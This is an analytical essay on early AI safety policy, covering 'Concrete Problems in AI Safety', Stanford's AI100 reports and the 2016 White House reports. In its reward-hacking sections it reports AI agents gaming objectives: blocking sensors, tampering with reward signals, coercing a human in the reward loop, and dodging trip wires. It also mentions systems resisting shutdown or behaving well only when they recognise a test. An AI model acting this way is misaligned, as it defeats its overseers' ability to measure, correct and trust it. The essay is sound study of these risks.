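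Another proposal was to penalise influence, so that the robot wouldn't take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it had no plans for the water. An existing measure called *empowerment* measures how precisely an agent can control what happens next. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that penalising empowerment wouldn't quite work. A button that cuts the power to a million houses has only two settings, so it counts as a single bit of empowerment. A robot penalised for empowerment might also break a vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later.

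"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests an experiment much more modest than the problem. A researcher puts an agent in a simulated room with a block to move and many vases, then checks whether it learns to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to. The researcher rearranges the vases each time so that the agent can't memorise where they are.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The 2015 document had already included an example, a vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt to collect it again. Amodei and colleagues also explained why such failures are likely to be common, and so aren't just the fault of careless designers.

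One reason is that a robot can't observe a clean office directly, only what its camera shows. If it gets its reward for seeing no mess, blocking the camera works as well as cleaning. Another is Goodhart's law, which the 2015 document had also cited. A designer might notice that robots that clean well use a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach. The robot could then pour bleach down the drain.

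The reward also has to be computed in a sensor or a chip, and a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with it. The paper calls this particularly concerning when a person is part of the reward process, because the agent would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

Milder versions had already occurred. Game-playing agents had found glitches that let them win. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby PC.

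"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed ten partial remedies for reward hacking. One is the trip wire, a deliberate loophole that an agent could exploit but shouldn't. The designers monitor the loophole and stop the agent if it uses it. This doesn't solve reward hacking, but it at least reveals it, unless the agent is capable enough to recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested an experiment with more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a device in a simulated world that lets an agent distort its own perceptions and appear to earn a high reward while achieving nothing in that world. Researchers could build many worlds in which such opportunities arise naturally and look for learning methods that keep agents pursuing the external goal.

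### Scalable oversight

The ideal objective for a cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn mostly from measures that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. These measures bring back the problem of reward hacking, because the robot could satisfy them by hiding dirt under a rug.

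In Conn's transcript, Baum thought a robot should be able to learn what to throw away without much difficulty. Amodei agreed about the robot but called it "a parable" about how subtle human preferences can be. For example, a concert ticket is valuable until the concert is over, and then it is rubbish. A robot that asked about every object would never throw away a ticket that was still valuable, but nobody would buy such a robot.

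The paper's main remedy is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes, but its designers judge it on all of them, so it has to learn which easy-to-check signals predict the real reward, and when. It might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and usually good enough. Hiding dirt wouldn't help the agent, because it would break the connection between the easy-to-check signal and the real reward.

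The proposed test uses a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Researchers show the program its reward in a random 10 percent of episodes and see whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw the reward in every episode. A program that ignores the other 90 percent needs roughly ten times as many episodes to learn, for example 10,000 instead of 1,000. A good method would need a number much closer to 1,000.

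### Safe exploration and distributional shift

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions that might turn out badly. In a video game, a bad action loses some points, but a robot helicopter may crash, and then it can't learn anything else. Engineers often handle this with a rule, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if they know in advance everything that could go wrong, which is much less likely with a power grid.

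Another approach is to let the system experiment freely only where it can recover from the worst available action. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another program has time to rescue it. Amodei and colleagues proposed simulated environments with many kinds of pitfalls that a clever agent could foresee. The aim would be a single design that avoids disaster in all of them. They thought safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems, and mainly wanted researchers to apply existing methods to newer systems.

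*Distributional shift* means that the situations a system meets in use differ from those it trained on. A cleaning robot trained in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a system in this position should usually perform well and should know when it is performing badly.

One remedy is to weight each training example x by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how often x occurs in training and p*(x) is how often it occurs in use. Suppose 90 percent of a speech recogniser's training recordings are quiet and 10 percent are noisy, and it gets 2 percent of words wrong in the quiet ones and 30 percent in the noisy ones. Its average error in training is 4.8 percent. If customers use it in noisy places half the time, each quiet recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each noisy one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.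 The estimated error rises to 16 percent, which is the rate customers will experience.

The method becomes unreliable when the two settings are very different. If only one training recording in a thousand were noisy, it would get a weight of 500, and a few recordings would determine the estimate. The method also assumes that a sound has the same correct transcription in both settings. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this assumption untestable, which is a particular problem for safety because the system could fail without anyone noticing.

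"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested trying to train a speech system whose confidence is accurate on noisy and accented speech, even if its transcriptions aren't very good. Some of its authors had built speech recognisers and had seen them make mistakes with high confidence.

Amodei gave a worse example from real life, in which Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training pictures that mostly showed white people. By date, this is clearly a short-term problem, and most people would call it racial bias. Amodei classified it by cause, as distributional shift. The paper's imagined accidents under the same heading include an agent that overloads a power grid because it is confident in a wrong estimate of how much electricity a region needs.

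### Speculation and the label "long-term"

In the introduction, Amodei and colleagues noted that much of the public discussion of accidents had been about extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that bringing them in could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

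This is a claim about how to hold a useful discussion. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not call the scenarios impossible or even unlikely, and its conclusion called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" than that of small ones. It also predicted that the five problems would become more important as reinforcement learning improved, as agents and their environments became more complex, and as systems acted with less supervision. A program that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, while one that controls an industrial process may do damage before anyone can step in.

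Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June 2016, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Olah repeated the complaint about speculation but described the five problems as "long-term research questions -- minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The paper presents them as "ready for experimentation today".

On the same day, Krakovna (2016) wrote in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, that the problems were relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Two months later Amodei said that the paper had focused on "shorter term issues", the opposite of how the other lead author had described the same list.

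Olah and Amodei probably didn't disagree about anything important. Olah seems to have been thinking of when the problems would do serious harm, and Amodei of which systems a researcher would study. Reward hacking has a fairly definite cause but no single date, because it was a minor nuisance that people could already study in 2016 and might be very dangerous later. This is probably the best reason for sorting risks by cause. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came close to giving it by describing its work as "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks, both short- and long-term".

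### What the paper borrowed and what it set aside

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called the people who worked on superintelligence the "Futurist Community", a cross-disciplinary group of academics and non-profits. It credited the Future of Humanity Institute with work on how AI systems might learn or carry out human preferences. It credited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with studying several of the paper's topics, "albeit at a more philosophical level". It said that neither institute had focused much on modern machine learning.

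That was a reasonable description, but "futurist" sounds slightly dismissive given how much the paper drew on these people's work. It describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal, and lists wireheading among the subjects MIRI had studied. It also says that an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents" had covered a version of the side-effects problem. The paper mainly added a connection to methods that machine-learning researchers already used, and experiments they could run.

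Unlike the 2015 research priorities, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also barely discusses verification. Amodei and colleagues admired the engineers who had formally verified the federal system that keeps aircraft from colliding, but noted that formal verification often isn't feasible for modern machine learning. Validity is the closest of the four 2015 headings to the wrong-objective problems.

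The paper also lists related subjects that it doesn't cover:

- privacy
- fairness
- security, meaning attacks on a legitimate system
- abuse, meaning attacks by people who use a system of their own
- transparency, or how to understand what complicated systems are doing
- policy, which includes the economic and social consequences

Many of these subjects had made up the short-term half of the 2015 document. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said that research on them had "both urgency and great promise" and might well overlap with its own. It left them out because they weren't accidents, without implying that accidents were more or less pressing.

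### Amodei's side of the argument

While watching the four White House symposia on AI that summer, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute noticed that researchers kept insisting people should talk only about short-term issues, but described their own work in terms of control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced AI. This led her to arrange the August conversation. She also mentioned that Andrew Ng of Baidu had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The other guest was Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

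Amodei said he had seen a gap between two bodies of work. One consisted of scattered technical papers on particular kinds of failure, many of them old and tied to one application. The other consisted of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's writings about machines smarter than people, which he found thought-provoking but too far from anything he could test. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant for the "middle space" between them, and dealt with systems that people were already building or would probably build in the next few years.

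He described his disagreement with researchers on long-term risk as "more tactical". He thought the extreme scenarios might eventually happen and was glad someone was considering them. In his view, many of Bostrom's scenarios would result if an extremely powerful system had the problems in the paper. He preferred problems where a researcher could make a guess, test it, find out which part was wrong and try again.

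According to Conn's transcript, the paper had been well received by almost everyone. The press had treated it as the work of serious engineers. Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of worries about long-term AI risk, had told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought Etzioni had earlier objected mostly to vagueness, because nobody had told him how to work on the problem. Amodei was describing his own paper's reception to a sympathetic interviewer, so his account should be discounted somewhat. Etzioni's remark is better evidence, since he had no obvious reason to be kind.

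Baum suspected that the greater obstacle was people who agreed politely and then went back to their own work. Because research depends on specialisation, Amodei didn't much mind if a large fraction of the field did that, as long as enough others took up the subject. He thought too few had done so a year earlier.

### Two submissions to the White House

A more independent test came within about a month, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy collected 161 public comments on AI (Felten and Lyons, 2016). The Future of Humanity Institute and X (formerly Google X) both recommended items from the paper's list, for very different reasons.

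Bostrom's submission for the institute, excerpted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, named four "shovel ready" research topics for addressing long-term concerns. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, are also on the list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The other two are interruptibility (making sure an algorithm has no incentive to resist human interference) and value learning.

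X had self-driving cars on the road in Arizona and was also developing delivery drones and internet balloons. In its submission, it generally agreed that the paper's five topics were the right technical challenges for anyone who wanted "better and safer real-world products". It didn't mention superintelligence. The same research therefore appealed to both X and a philosopher worried about the fate of humanity.

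X's support was hardly surprising, since X and Google belonged to the same parent company and several of the paper's authors worked at Google. Bostrom's choice shows that people worried about the long term accepted at least two of the paper's problems as their own, but not that the paper had influenced him, because he cited Christiano for scalable oversight and a 2011 paper for reward hacking.

The same terms also had slightly different meanings in the two submissions. For Bostrom, scalable oversight would let algorithms behave "as if under close human oversight even when operating with increased autonomy". X described it as "creating systems that are independent enough not to need constant supervision". A company could achieve what X described by building a more competent robot and watching it less, without solving Bostrom's problem. Similarly, X wanted systems that work well outside their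 training environment, but left out the paper's other requirement, that systems recognise when they are not working well.

Google's submission used the labels in another way. It cited the paper for its approach to safety and separately praised researchers studying "short-term questions of bias and discrimination", which suggests that Google considered the paper's questions to be different. Olah would presumably have agreed that they were.

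### What the list and the word "accident" leave out

The list includes little about problems that arise only in very capable systems. The 2015 document included questions about how a system could prove that its improved successor was safe, how to contain a dangerous system and how to build one that doesn't resist shutdown. Amodei and colleagues didn't discuss proofs about successors. They mentioned isolating an agent from its reward signal as one possible defence against reward hacking, and discussed shutdown mostly in a parenthetical remark.

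Andrew Critch of MIRI gave the White House a reason to worry about this kind of omission, though he didn't mention the paper. He wrote that in machine learning it is often faster to build something and see what happens than to work out the result in advance. He thought this approach was useful for the time being but wrong for superintelligent machines, where researchers should look for failures beforehand, as computer-security experts do. Amodei's cycle of testing and correcting, which works only if people survive the failed tests, is the method Critch had in mind.

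Amodei would presumably reply that nobody had a superintelligent machine to study, and that researchers who understood reward hacking in simple agents would be better prepared for it in powerful ones. I think this is right about reward hacking and side effects. It is less convincing about a system that behaves well during tests because it recognises them, since simple agents can't do that and studying them therefore reveals little about it. The paper mentions this possibility in its caveat about trip wires but doesn't pursue it.

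Still, this shows only that the list was incomplete, and Krakovna had already called it "likely non-exhaustive". MIRI had the strongest reason to complain, but it recommended the paper in its own submission, next to its research agendas on advanced systems, so it apparently considered the paper a useful supplement.

The word "accident" is limited in a different way, because it judges a system by its designer's intentions. Suppose a lender trains a system to find people who will accept ruinous interest rates. If the system finds them, there has been no accident, however badly the borrowers fare, because the system did what the lender wanted. It isn't clearly "abuse" either, since the paper's example of abuse is a criminal who trains a hacking program. Harm that a company knows about and profits from doesn't fit well anywhere in the paper.

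One of the paper's examples shows the same bias. An ad system displays popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular, until a brief burst of interest turns into permanent dominance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that a company can detect or replace such a system with only "a temporary loss of revenue", which counts the company's loss and nobody else's.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does say, in its section on side effects, that the real aim is to avoid harming other people's interests. It also never claims that accidents are the only risk, and a paper about engineering errors can't do much about a lender who isn't making a mistake. A regulator who relied on this paper alone would miss that lender, but the paper directs such readers to work on fairness and policy too.

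A company that called its system's behaviour an "accident" in the paper's sense would be admitting quite a lot. The definition refers to poor design and includes cases where designers "are not careful about the learning process", and courts have long held people responsible for carelessness without proof of intent. This counts against the worry that the word lets companies off too lightly. Baum, who raised liability in the conversation, thought it hard to blame programmers for harm they never meant to cause.

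## Why did Stanford's AI100 panel stop at 2030?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had separated short-term from long-term problems by capability, and Amodei and colleagues had sorted problems by cause. The first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) set its scope by date, and its panel looked only fifteen years ahead, to 2030. That was a short period for a project that Stanford had agreed to host for at least a century, and whose founder had asked about much more distant dangers.

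### The founding memo

The project's founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), listed eighteen sample topics. Most concerned matters such as privacy, law and the slow adoption of AI in hospitals, but one was "Loss of control of AI systems". Under that heading, Horvitz asked whether superintelligences that ignore human wishes are possible, and whether they would emerge slowly or in a sudden "singularity". He also asked what research would help people understand and prevent a dangerous intelligence explosion.

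Horvitz didn't endorse these fears. He thought delays in putting useful AI to work were already causing deaths, and he expected those delays to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced. But he thought anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", through study as well as communication. A study might show that the feared outcome was infeasible, or show how to make it less likely. Either result would have been useful, so it is fair to judge the first report partly by whether it produced one.

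### The charge to the panel

The panel got the 2030 date from its instructions, which a standing committee of seven, chaired by Barbara Grosz of Harvard, wrote in the summer of 2015. According to the preface of AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the committee also considered surveying AI's subfields, studying a single technology such as machine learning, and studying one area of use such as healthcare. It preferred "AI and Life in 2030" because the uses of AI would affect one another and the rest of society. Grosz and Stone later explained that cities suited this purpose because many of the technologies would probably come together there.

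The study's scope was narrowed partly because time was short. When AI100 began in December 2014, the committee expected to have several years to plan its first study. Within months, AI was entering daily life and attracting so much public attention that the committee shortened the schedule. The seventeen panel members started work in mid-autumn 2015, brainstormed online, drafted several sections in one day at a conference the following February, and published on 1 September 2016. Grosz and Stone wrote that this left too little time to consider how much cities differ around the world, so the committee chose to focus on a typical North American city. The rush also meant that the panel represented fewer countries and disciplines than the committee had wanted, as some readers pointed out.

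The stated reasons explain the choice of a North American city, but neither the preface nor Grosz and Stone gave a reason for choosing fifteen years. The most likely explanation is that someone who plans roads or trains teachers can use a forecast for 2030 but not one for 2090. AI100 also intended to convene a new panel every five years, so no single report had to cover the century.

This kind of rolling window may give too little warning of problems that take a long time to solve. Suppose panels report in 2016, 2021, 2026 and 2031, and each looks fifteen years ahead. The 2026 panel's window would end in 2041, so the 2031 panel would be the first to consider a danger arriving in 2045, fourteen years before it arrived. In general, panels would have between ten and fifteen years' notice, provided they recognised the danger as soon as it fell within their window. That is plenty of time to rewrite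 traffic law, but too little for a problem that needs twenty years of research. Nobody in 2016 knew how long it would take to learn to control a superintelligent machine.

### Eight parts of city life

The panel divided city life into eight domains. For each, it looked back to 2000 to see what AI had already changed, then forward to 2030.

| Domain | What the panel expected or hoped for by 2030 | Main difficulty |
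| --- | --- | --- |
| Transport | Self-driving cars and trucks, and flying vehicles | Safe, reliable hardware |
| Home and service robots | Robots that deliver packages and clean offices | Safe, reliable hardware |
| Healthcare | Better health for millions of patients | Working smoothly with human experts |
| Education | More personalised teaching, alongside human teachers | Working smoothly with human experts |
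| Low-resource communities | Predictive models, for example to find children at risk of lead poisoning | Public trust |
| Public safety and security | Heavy use of cameras, drones, fraud detection and predictive policing | Public trust |
| Employment and workplace | Machines that take over tasks more often than whole jobs | Fear that machines will marginalise people |
| Entertainment | More interactive and personalised entertainment | Less contact between people |

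The panel based its forecasts on past progress, which kept them modest. Home robots, for example, had so far mostly been vacuum cleaners, and the panel expected the high cost of reliable machinery to limit robots to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. Extrapolation works if a field advances steadily, and the panel thought AI did. It wrote that AI technologies improve "in a continual, incremental way" rather than arriving suddenly and unexpectedly.

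The choice of a city also ruled out military uses, so the panel could consider a police drone over Chicago but not the same drone over a battlefield. The preface said this did not mean military uses were unimportant, and Grosz and Stone expected later panels to take them up. The exclusion had nothing to do with how soon military AI would arrive. Horvitz had made warfare one of his eighteen topics and noted that weapon systems had used AI for decades.

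### "No imminent threat"

The report's best-known finding is that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The AI100 panel reasoned that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that nobody was likely to in the near future.

The word "imminent" makes the panel's claim fairly weak. The panel looked only as far as 2030, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 could have signed the sentence without contradiction.

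The panel's reason supports its finding only if a machine needs self-sustaining long-term goals to threaten humankind. The summary doesn't define the phrase, but presumably a goal is self-sustaining if the machine keeps pursuing it without instructions. But a system could resist shutdown, a danger the 2015 research priorities document had raised, without having such a goal. People can also do great harm with a system that has no goals of its own. The panel acknowledged elsewhere that people would be able to use AI for harmful purposes, but its reason doesn't cover that case.

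The committee also had not asked the panel to investigate threats to humankind. It had asked about daily life in cities, and none of the eight domains deals with general AI or loss of control. The panel's finding about such threats is therefore the opinion of seventeen well-informed people and, unlike their forecast about cars, not a result of their inquiry. Their opinion still deserves considerable weight for the next few years, since they knew what laboratories were building, but it deserves less the further ahead one looks.

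In its overview the panel went further and wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The claim about what is possible has no time limit, and the panel gave no argument for it there. It also fits badly with the panel's own account of intelligence, in which a calculator differs from a human brain only in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. If those are differences of degree, it is hard to see why engineers couldn't eventually build a machine that exceeds the brain in each of them. Perhaps the panel meant only the robots in films, but many readers would have taken the sentence to cover superhuman machines in general.

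The panel had a motive for being reassuring. It warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear, the resulting missteps would slow AI development or drive it underground, which would also hinder safety work. This is a sensible reason to avoid alarming people needlessly, but it isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

Two years later Grosz and Stone wrote that "general purpose AI", by which they meant a capability that engineers could build into any device to make it more intelligent, "remains science fiction". They argued that driving a car and folding laundry make different demands on reasoning and need different algorithms. People can do both, so they tend to assume, wrongly, that a machine that has mastered one is close to mastering the other.

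That was a good description of most AI in 2018. It shows that progress on specialised systems didn't amount to progress on general ones, but it doesn't rule out someone finding a single method that could learn both tasks. "Science fiction" also lacks the time limit that "imminent" implies. Grosz and Stone were more careful earlier in the same article, calling generalised intelligence "much further from realization" than the specialised kind, which allows that researchers might eventually achieve it.

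### Cars, jobs and the use of a date

The panel had a stronger basis for its predictions about transport. It predicted that autonomous vehicles would soon be common. As cars came to drive better than people, city-dwellers would own fewer of them, live further from work and spend their time differently. The panel also expected traffic jams and parking problems to disappear. In his slides on the report, Horvitz added that public transport might become a service of small on-demand vehicles.

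Anyone will be able to check most of these forecasts in 2030. Cities keep records of registered cars, census-takers ask people about their journeys to work, and traffic engineers measure delays. Suppose the average household in some city owned 1.8 cars in 2016 and owns 1.5 in 2030. The forecast of fewer cars would be right, but higher parking charges could have caused the drop, so a checker would also want to know how many trips people took in driverless cars. "Commonplace" is harder to score because the panel attached no number to it. If one trip in fifty is driverless, a panel member and a critic might disagree about whether that is commonplace.

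The forecasts are also specific enough for a reader to notice a tension between longer commutes and the end of traffic jams. If the average commute grows from 10 miles to 15, commuters travel 50% farther, and cars that drive empty to their next passenger add to the total mileage. Traffic jams would disappear only if driverless cars used the roads far more efficiently than human drivers do, or if many more passengers shared cars.

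Stopping at 2030 also helped the panel address policy. If driverless cars will be on the road within fifteen years, someone has to decide soon who is responsible when one crashes. The panel could roughly identify who would make that decision, since at least sixteen US agencies already governed parts of the economy related to AI. It recommended that every level of government acquire technical expertise, and that public and private funders spend more on research into fairness, security, privacy and the effects of AI on society.

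The panel suggested privacy law as a model for regulation, because its broad legal duties, strict transparency requirements and real enforcement had encouraged companies to hire specialists and develop their own procedures. In his slides, Horvitz warns against regulating "AI" in general, because the risks differ so much from one domain to another. The panel would have struggled to give advice this specific about a machine that nobody could yet describe.

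On employment, however, the panel looked beyond the near term. It expected AI to replace tasks more than whole jobs at first, although it thought taxi and truck drivers might lose their jobs altogether. In the "longer term", which it did not date, it thought AI might become a radically different way of creating wealth, and that everyone should then be entitled to a share. The worry behind this, according to Horvitz's slides, was that owning intellectual capital would come to matter more than labour, and that many people's work might no longer pay for the standard of living they wanted. The panel concluded that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the gains.

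Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had made much the same case for research on superintelligence. The panel accepted that reasoning for wealth but did not apply it to loss of control. It could have defended this difference by arguing that machines had already begun to displace workers, whereas none had shown any sign of escaping its operators. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the evidence for each problem, not on whether the problem falls before 2030.

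### Reception

The press quickly took up the message. Grosz and Stone listed The New York Times, the BBC and NPR among the outlets that covered the report. GeekWire, a technology news site, told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares "at least for the next 15 years". This wording kept the 15-year limit, which someone who read only "no cause for concern" could easily miss.

The report also drew attention from governments. Finland's prime minister, Juha Sipilä, invited Peter Stone, the panel's chair, to speak when Sipilä announced a national AI strategy in February 2017. Grosz and Stone also credited the report with helping to shape the White House workshops on AI and the reports that followed. The claim about the workshops is doubtful because the White House held them before the panel published in September 2016, though members may have shared their ideas earlier. The report did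 come out in time to influence the White House reports of October. Other people asked to translate it, and teachers used it in AI classes. Grosz and Stone were describing the success of their own project, but the invitations and translation requests are plausible.

The panel's sober tone probably helped, since an official could cite the report on liability or policing without appearing to take a side on superintelligence. The drawback was that the panel didn't answer the founding memo's question about loss of control. Horvitz had wanted a study that either showed the danger to be infeasible or helped people reduce it, but the panel offered reassurance without doing that study. It also listed no warning signs, so later readers couldn't tell from the report what evidence would show that the "near future" was over.

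### The 2021 and 2026 reports

The second panel dropped both the focus on a city and the 2030 date. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the standing committee gave the panel's seventeen researchers and experts fourteen questions on subjects such as the most important advances, the major dangers and public perceptions of AI. Later panels were to answer the same questions, which would make the reports easier to compare.

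The second panel's question about major dangers had no time limit, so the panel was free to consider loss of control at length. Its 2021 report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, still emphasised the present, so dropping the date apparently wasn't enough to make distant dangers central to the project. GeekWire summarised the report as a call for attention to everyday applications of AI and the ways people were abusing them.

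AI100's leaders took a longer view in their own writing. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which Stone co-wrote, suggested that the next several decades might be a turning point for humanity comparable to the industrial revolution.

The third report came out on 10 November 2026. It is 127 pages long, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026) describes how the panel answered twelve standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments.

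Two of the twelve main findings that Smith lists concern subjects the first panel left out. One is that military AI has gone from hypothetical speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". The part about active conflicts completes the work that Grosz and Stone had left to future panels, but describing earlier military AI as hypothetical is odd, given that Horvitz's memo had described decades of AI in weapons. The other finding is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", which recalls the phrase Grosz and Stone had used for general-purpose AI eight years earlier.

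The third panel was also much less confident about forecasting than the first, which had looked 15 years ahead. The third panel observed that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be in 2026, and it expected the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continued.

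## How did the 2016 White House reports justify setting superintelligence aside?

The AI100 panel left superintelligence out mainly because it had been asked to look only as far as 2030. Six weeks after the panel published, the White House set superintelligence aside for a different reason. It argued that, in the near future, the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified.

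### The consultation and the three reports

In May 2016 the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science staff, announced four public workshops on AI. The final report counted five, apparently by including an event at a summit for entrepreneurs in Palo Alto. According to the National Science and Technology Council, more than 2,000 people attended in person between late May and early July. The Office published the 161 written comments in September.

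The three reports that followed handled long-term concerns differently. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from October, set a rule for how much weight officials should give them. Its companion, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), listed long-term safety among the research subjects the federal government should fund. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, from December, dealt with jobs. In October, the Council had asked for this report by the end of the year because it thought a separate White House group should handle the economic questions.

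In October the National Science and Technology Council said AI's main economic effect "in the short term" would be to automate tasks that machines couldn't do before. It expected that the government would probably have to step in to spread the benefits. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told the New York workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there wasn't enough of it, which suggests that he wasn't worried about superintelligence. He wanted faster productivity growth, and a study of 17 countries had found that robots added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth between 1993 and 2007.

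### What the public told the White House

MIRI published excerpts from the comments that dealt with AI safety or long-term issues. The excerpts aren't a representative sample of all 161 comments, but they show how widely the respondents disagreed.

| Respondent | View of superintelligence or general AI | What it wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI | Most AI researchers are sceptical | Research on AI safety engineering; possible limits on the speed and scale of machine decisions |
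| AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM SIGAI) | Decades away, and may never happen | A public debate that demystifies AI |
| US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby | The fears depend on machines becoming conscious | Scrutiny of the people who use AI |
| Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank | A speculative risk that nobody has quantified | No alarming language from officials |
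| MIRI | Advanced systems may pursue the wrong goals too well | Technical research and cooperation between developers; no broad regulation |
| Boeing | General AI has "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" | Long-term work on the ethics of general AI |

The Chamber of Commerce answered an argument that its opponents weren't making. It wrote that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit", so a machine would need a will of its own to go rogue. But a cleaning robot that switches off its camera to avoid seeing dirt has no will of its own, and is doing something its designers permitted. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in his submission that researchers' worries had little to do with machines waking up. They feared systems that would pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals didn't match what people intended.

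The Niskanen Center was right that nobody could reliably measure the risk, and that officials therefore shouldn't talk as if it were known. But it also wanted "doomsday scenarios" kept out of serious policy discussion, which doesn't follow, because a risk that nobody can measure may still be large.

In its submission, AAAI complained about "false perceptions of threat" and blamed Bostrom's book and several celebrities for misleading the public. Yet it also asked the government to consider limiting how fast and how widely machines make decisions in some settings, so that people could still supervise them. Its example was high-speed financial trading, where firms had already begun an "arms race" to decide as quickly as possible. MIRI asked for nothing so restrictive, so respondents' opinions about superintelligence were evidently a poor guide to how much control they wanted over AI.

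The National Science and Technology Council reported that the respondents generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise for the time being.

### The argument

The National Science and Technology Council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument takes up less than a page:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
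2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for speculative later risks is to tackle the milder ones that already exist, while paying for some research on the later ones.
4. Long-term concerns should therefore have little impact on current policy.

The same paragraph ends by concluding that these concerns "should not be the main driver" of AI policy, which hardly anyone in 2016 thought they should be. This is weaker than the first conclusion, because a concern can influence policy a good deal without being its main driver. Readers who wanted superintelligence ignored could cite the first conclusion, while those who wanted it taken seriously could accept the second.

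The claim about policies also depends on the claim about dates, so the whole argument depends on the forecast. The right policies can be the same whether or not the fears are justified only if there is plenty of time. If general AI were five years off, a government that took the fears seriously would surely want to do much more than one that didn't.

### How far away was general AI?

The National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it described as a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was "at least decades" away. The cover letter called broad human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. In the research plan, however, the Council wrote that most AI researchers thought general AI was decades away but that there was "no general consensus".

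The policy report also cites a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half of the respondents thought that human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. That date was 24 years away, which barely fits "decades," but the survey is hard to reconcile with the cover letter's claim that such AI was very unlikely by 2036. A respondent who gave exactly even odds by 2040 and spread the probability evenly over the 24 years would give about 42 percent by 2036. To give only 10 percent by 2036, she would have to put the other 40 percentage points in the last four years, for no obvious reason.

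The Council had some grounds for discounting the survey. It cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. It also cited a broader review of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips.

But the poor record of long-range forecasting also counts against the Council's own prediction, made 20 years ahead, that general AI was very unlikely before 2036. Past optimism is a reason to doubt early dates, but it doesn't justify much confidence in a late one. If forecasts beyond ten years are close to worthless, the government didn't know how long it had and should have treated general AI by 2036 as a real possibility.

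### Would the policies have been the same?

The best evidence for the Council's claim is what the groups most worried about superintelligence asked for. MIRI wanted research and opposed broad regulation, the Future of Life Institute asked for more money for several research agendas, and the Future of Humanity Institute suggested research topics. When the report came out, MIRI called the recommendations on general AI "reasonable". If these groups wanted roughly what the government was going to do anyway, the claim was at least plausible in 2016.

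The case for setting superintelligence aside was plausible partly because the government's proposals already included some precautions. The National Science and Technology Council recommended that officials watch for signs of general AI at home and abroad, and that the government fund long-term research. Both measures have other uses, such as early warning of a foreign breakthrough. But the Council presented long-term research partly as a way to learn how people might manage the challenges of more capable AI, so fears about superintelligence had already had some effect on policy. The measures were also cheap enough to be worth having even for someone who doubted the danger.

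The recommendations also leave out amounts. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Suppose the right share for long-term safety was 1 percent if the fears were groundless and 10 percent if they were justified. The right amount would then have been $11 million or $110 million. "Invest in long-term research" describes both policies, but spending the smaller amount when the fears were justified would have left safety research with a tenth of the money it needed.

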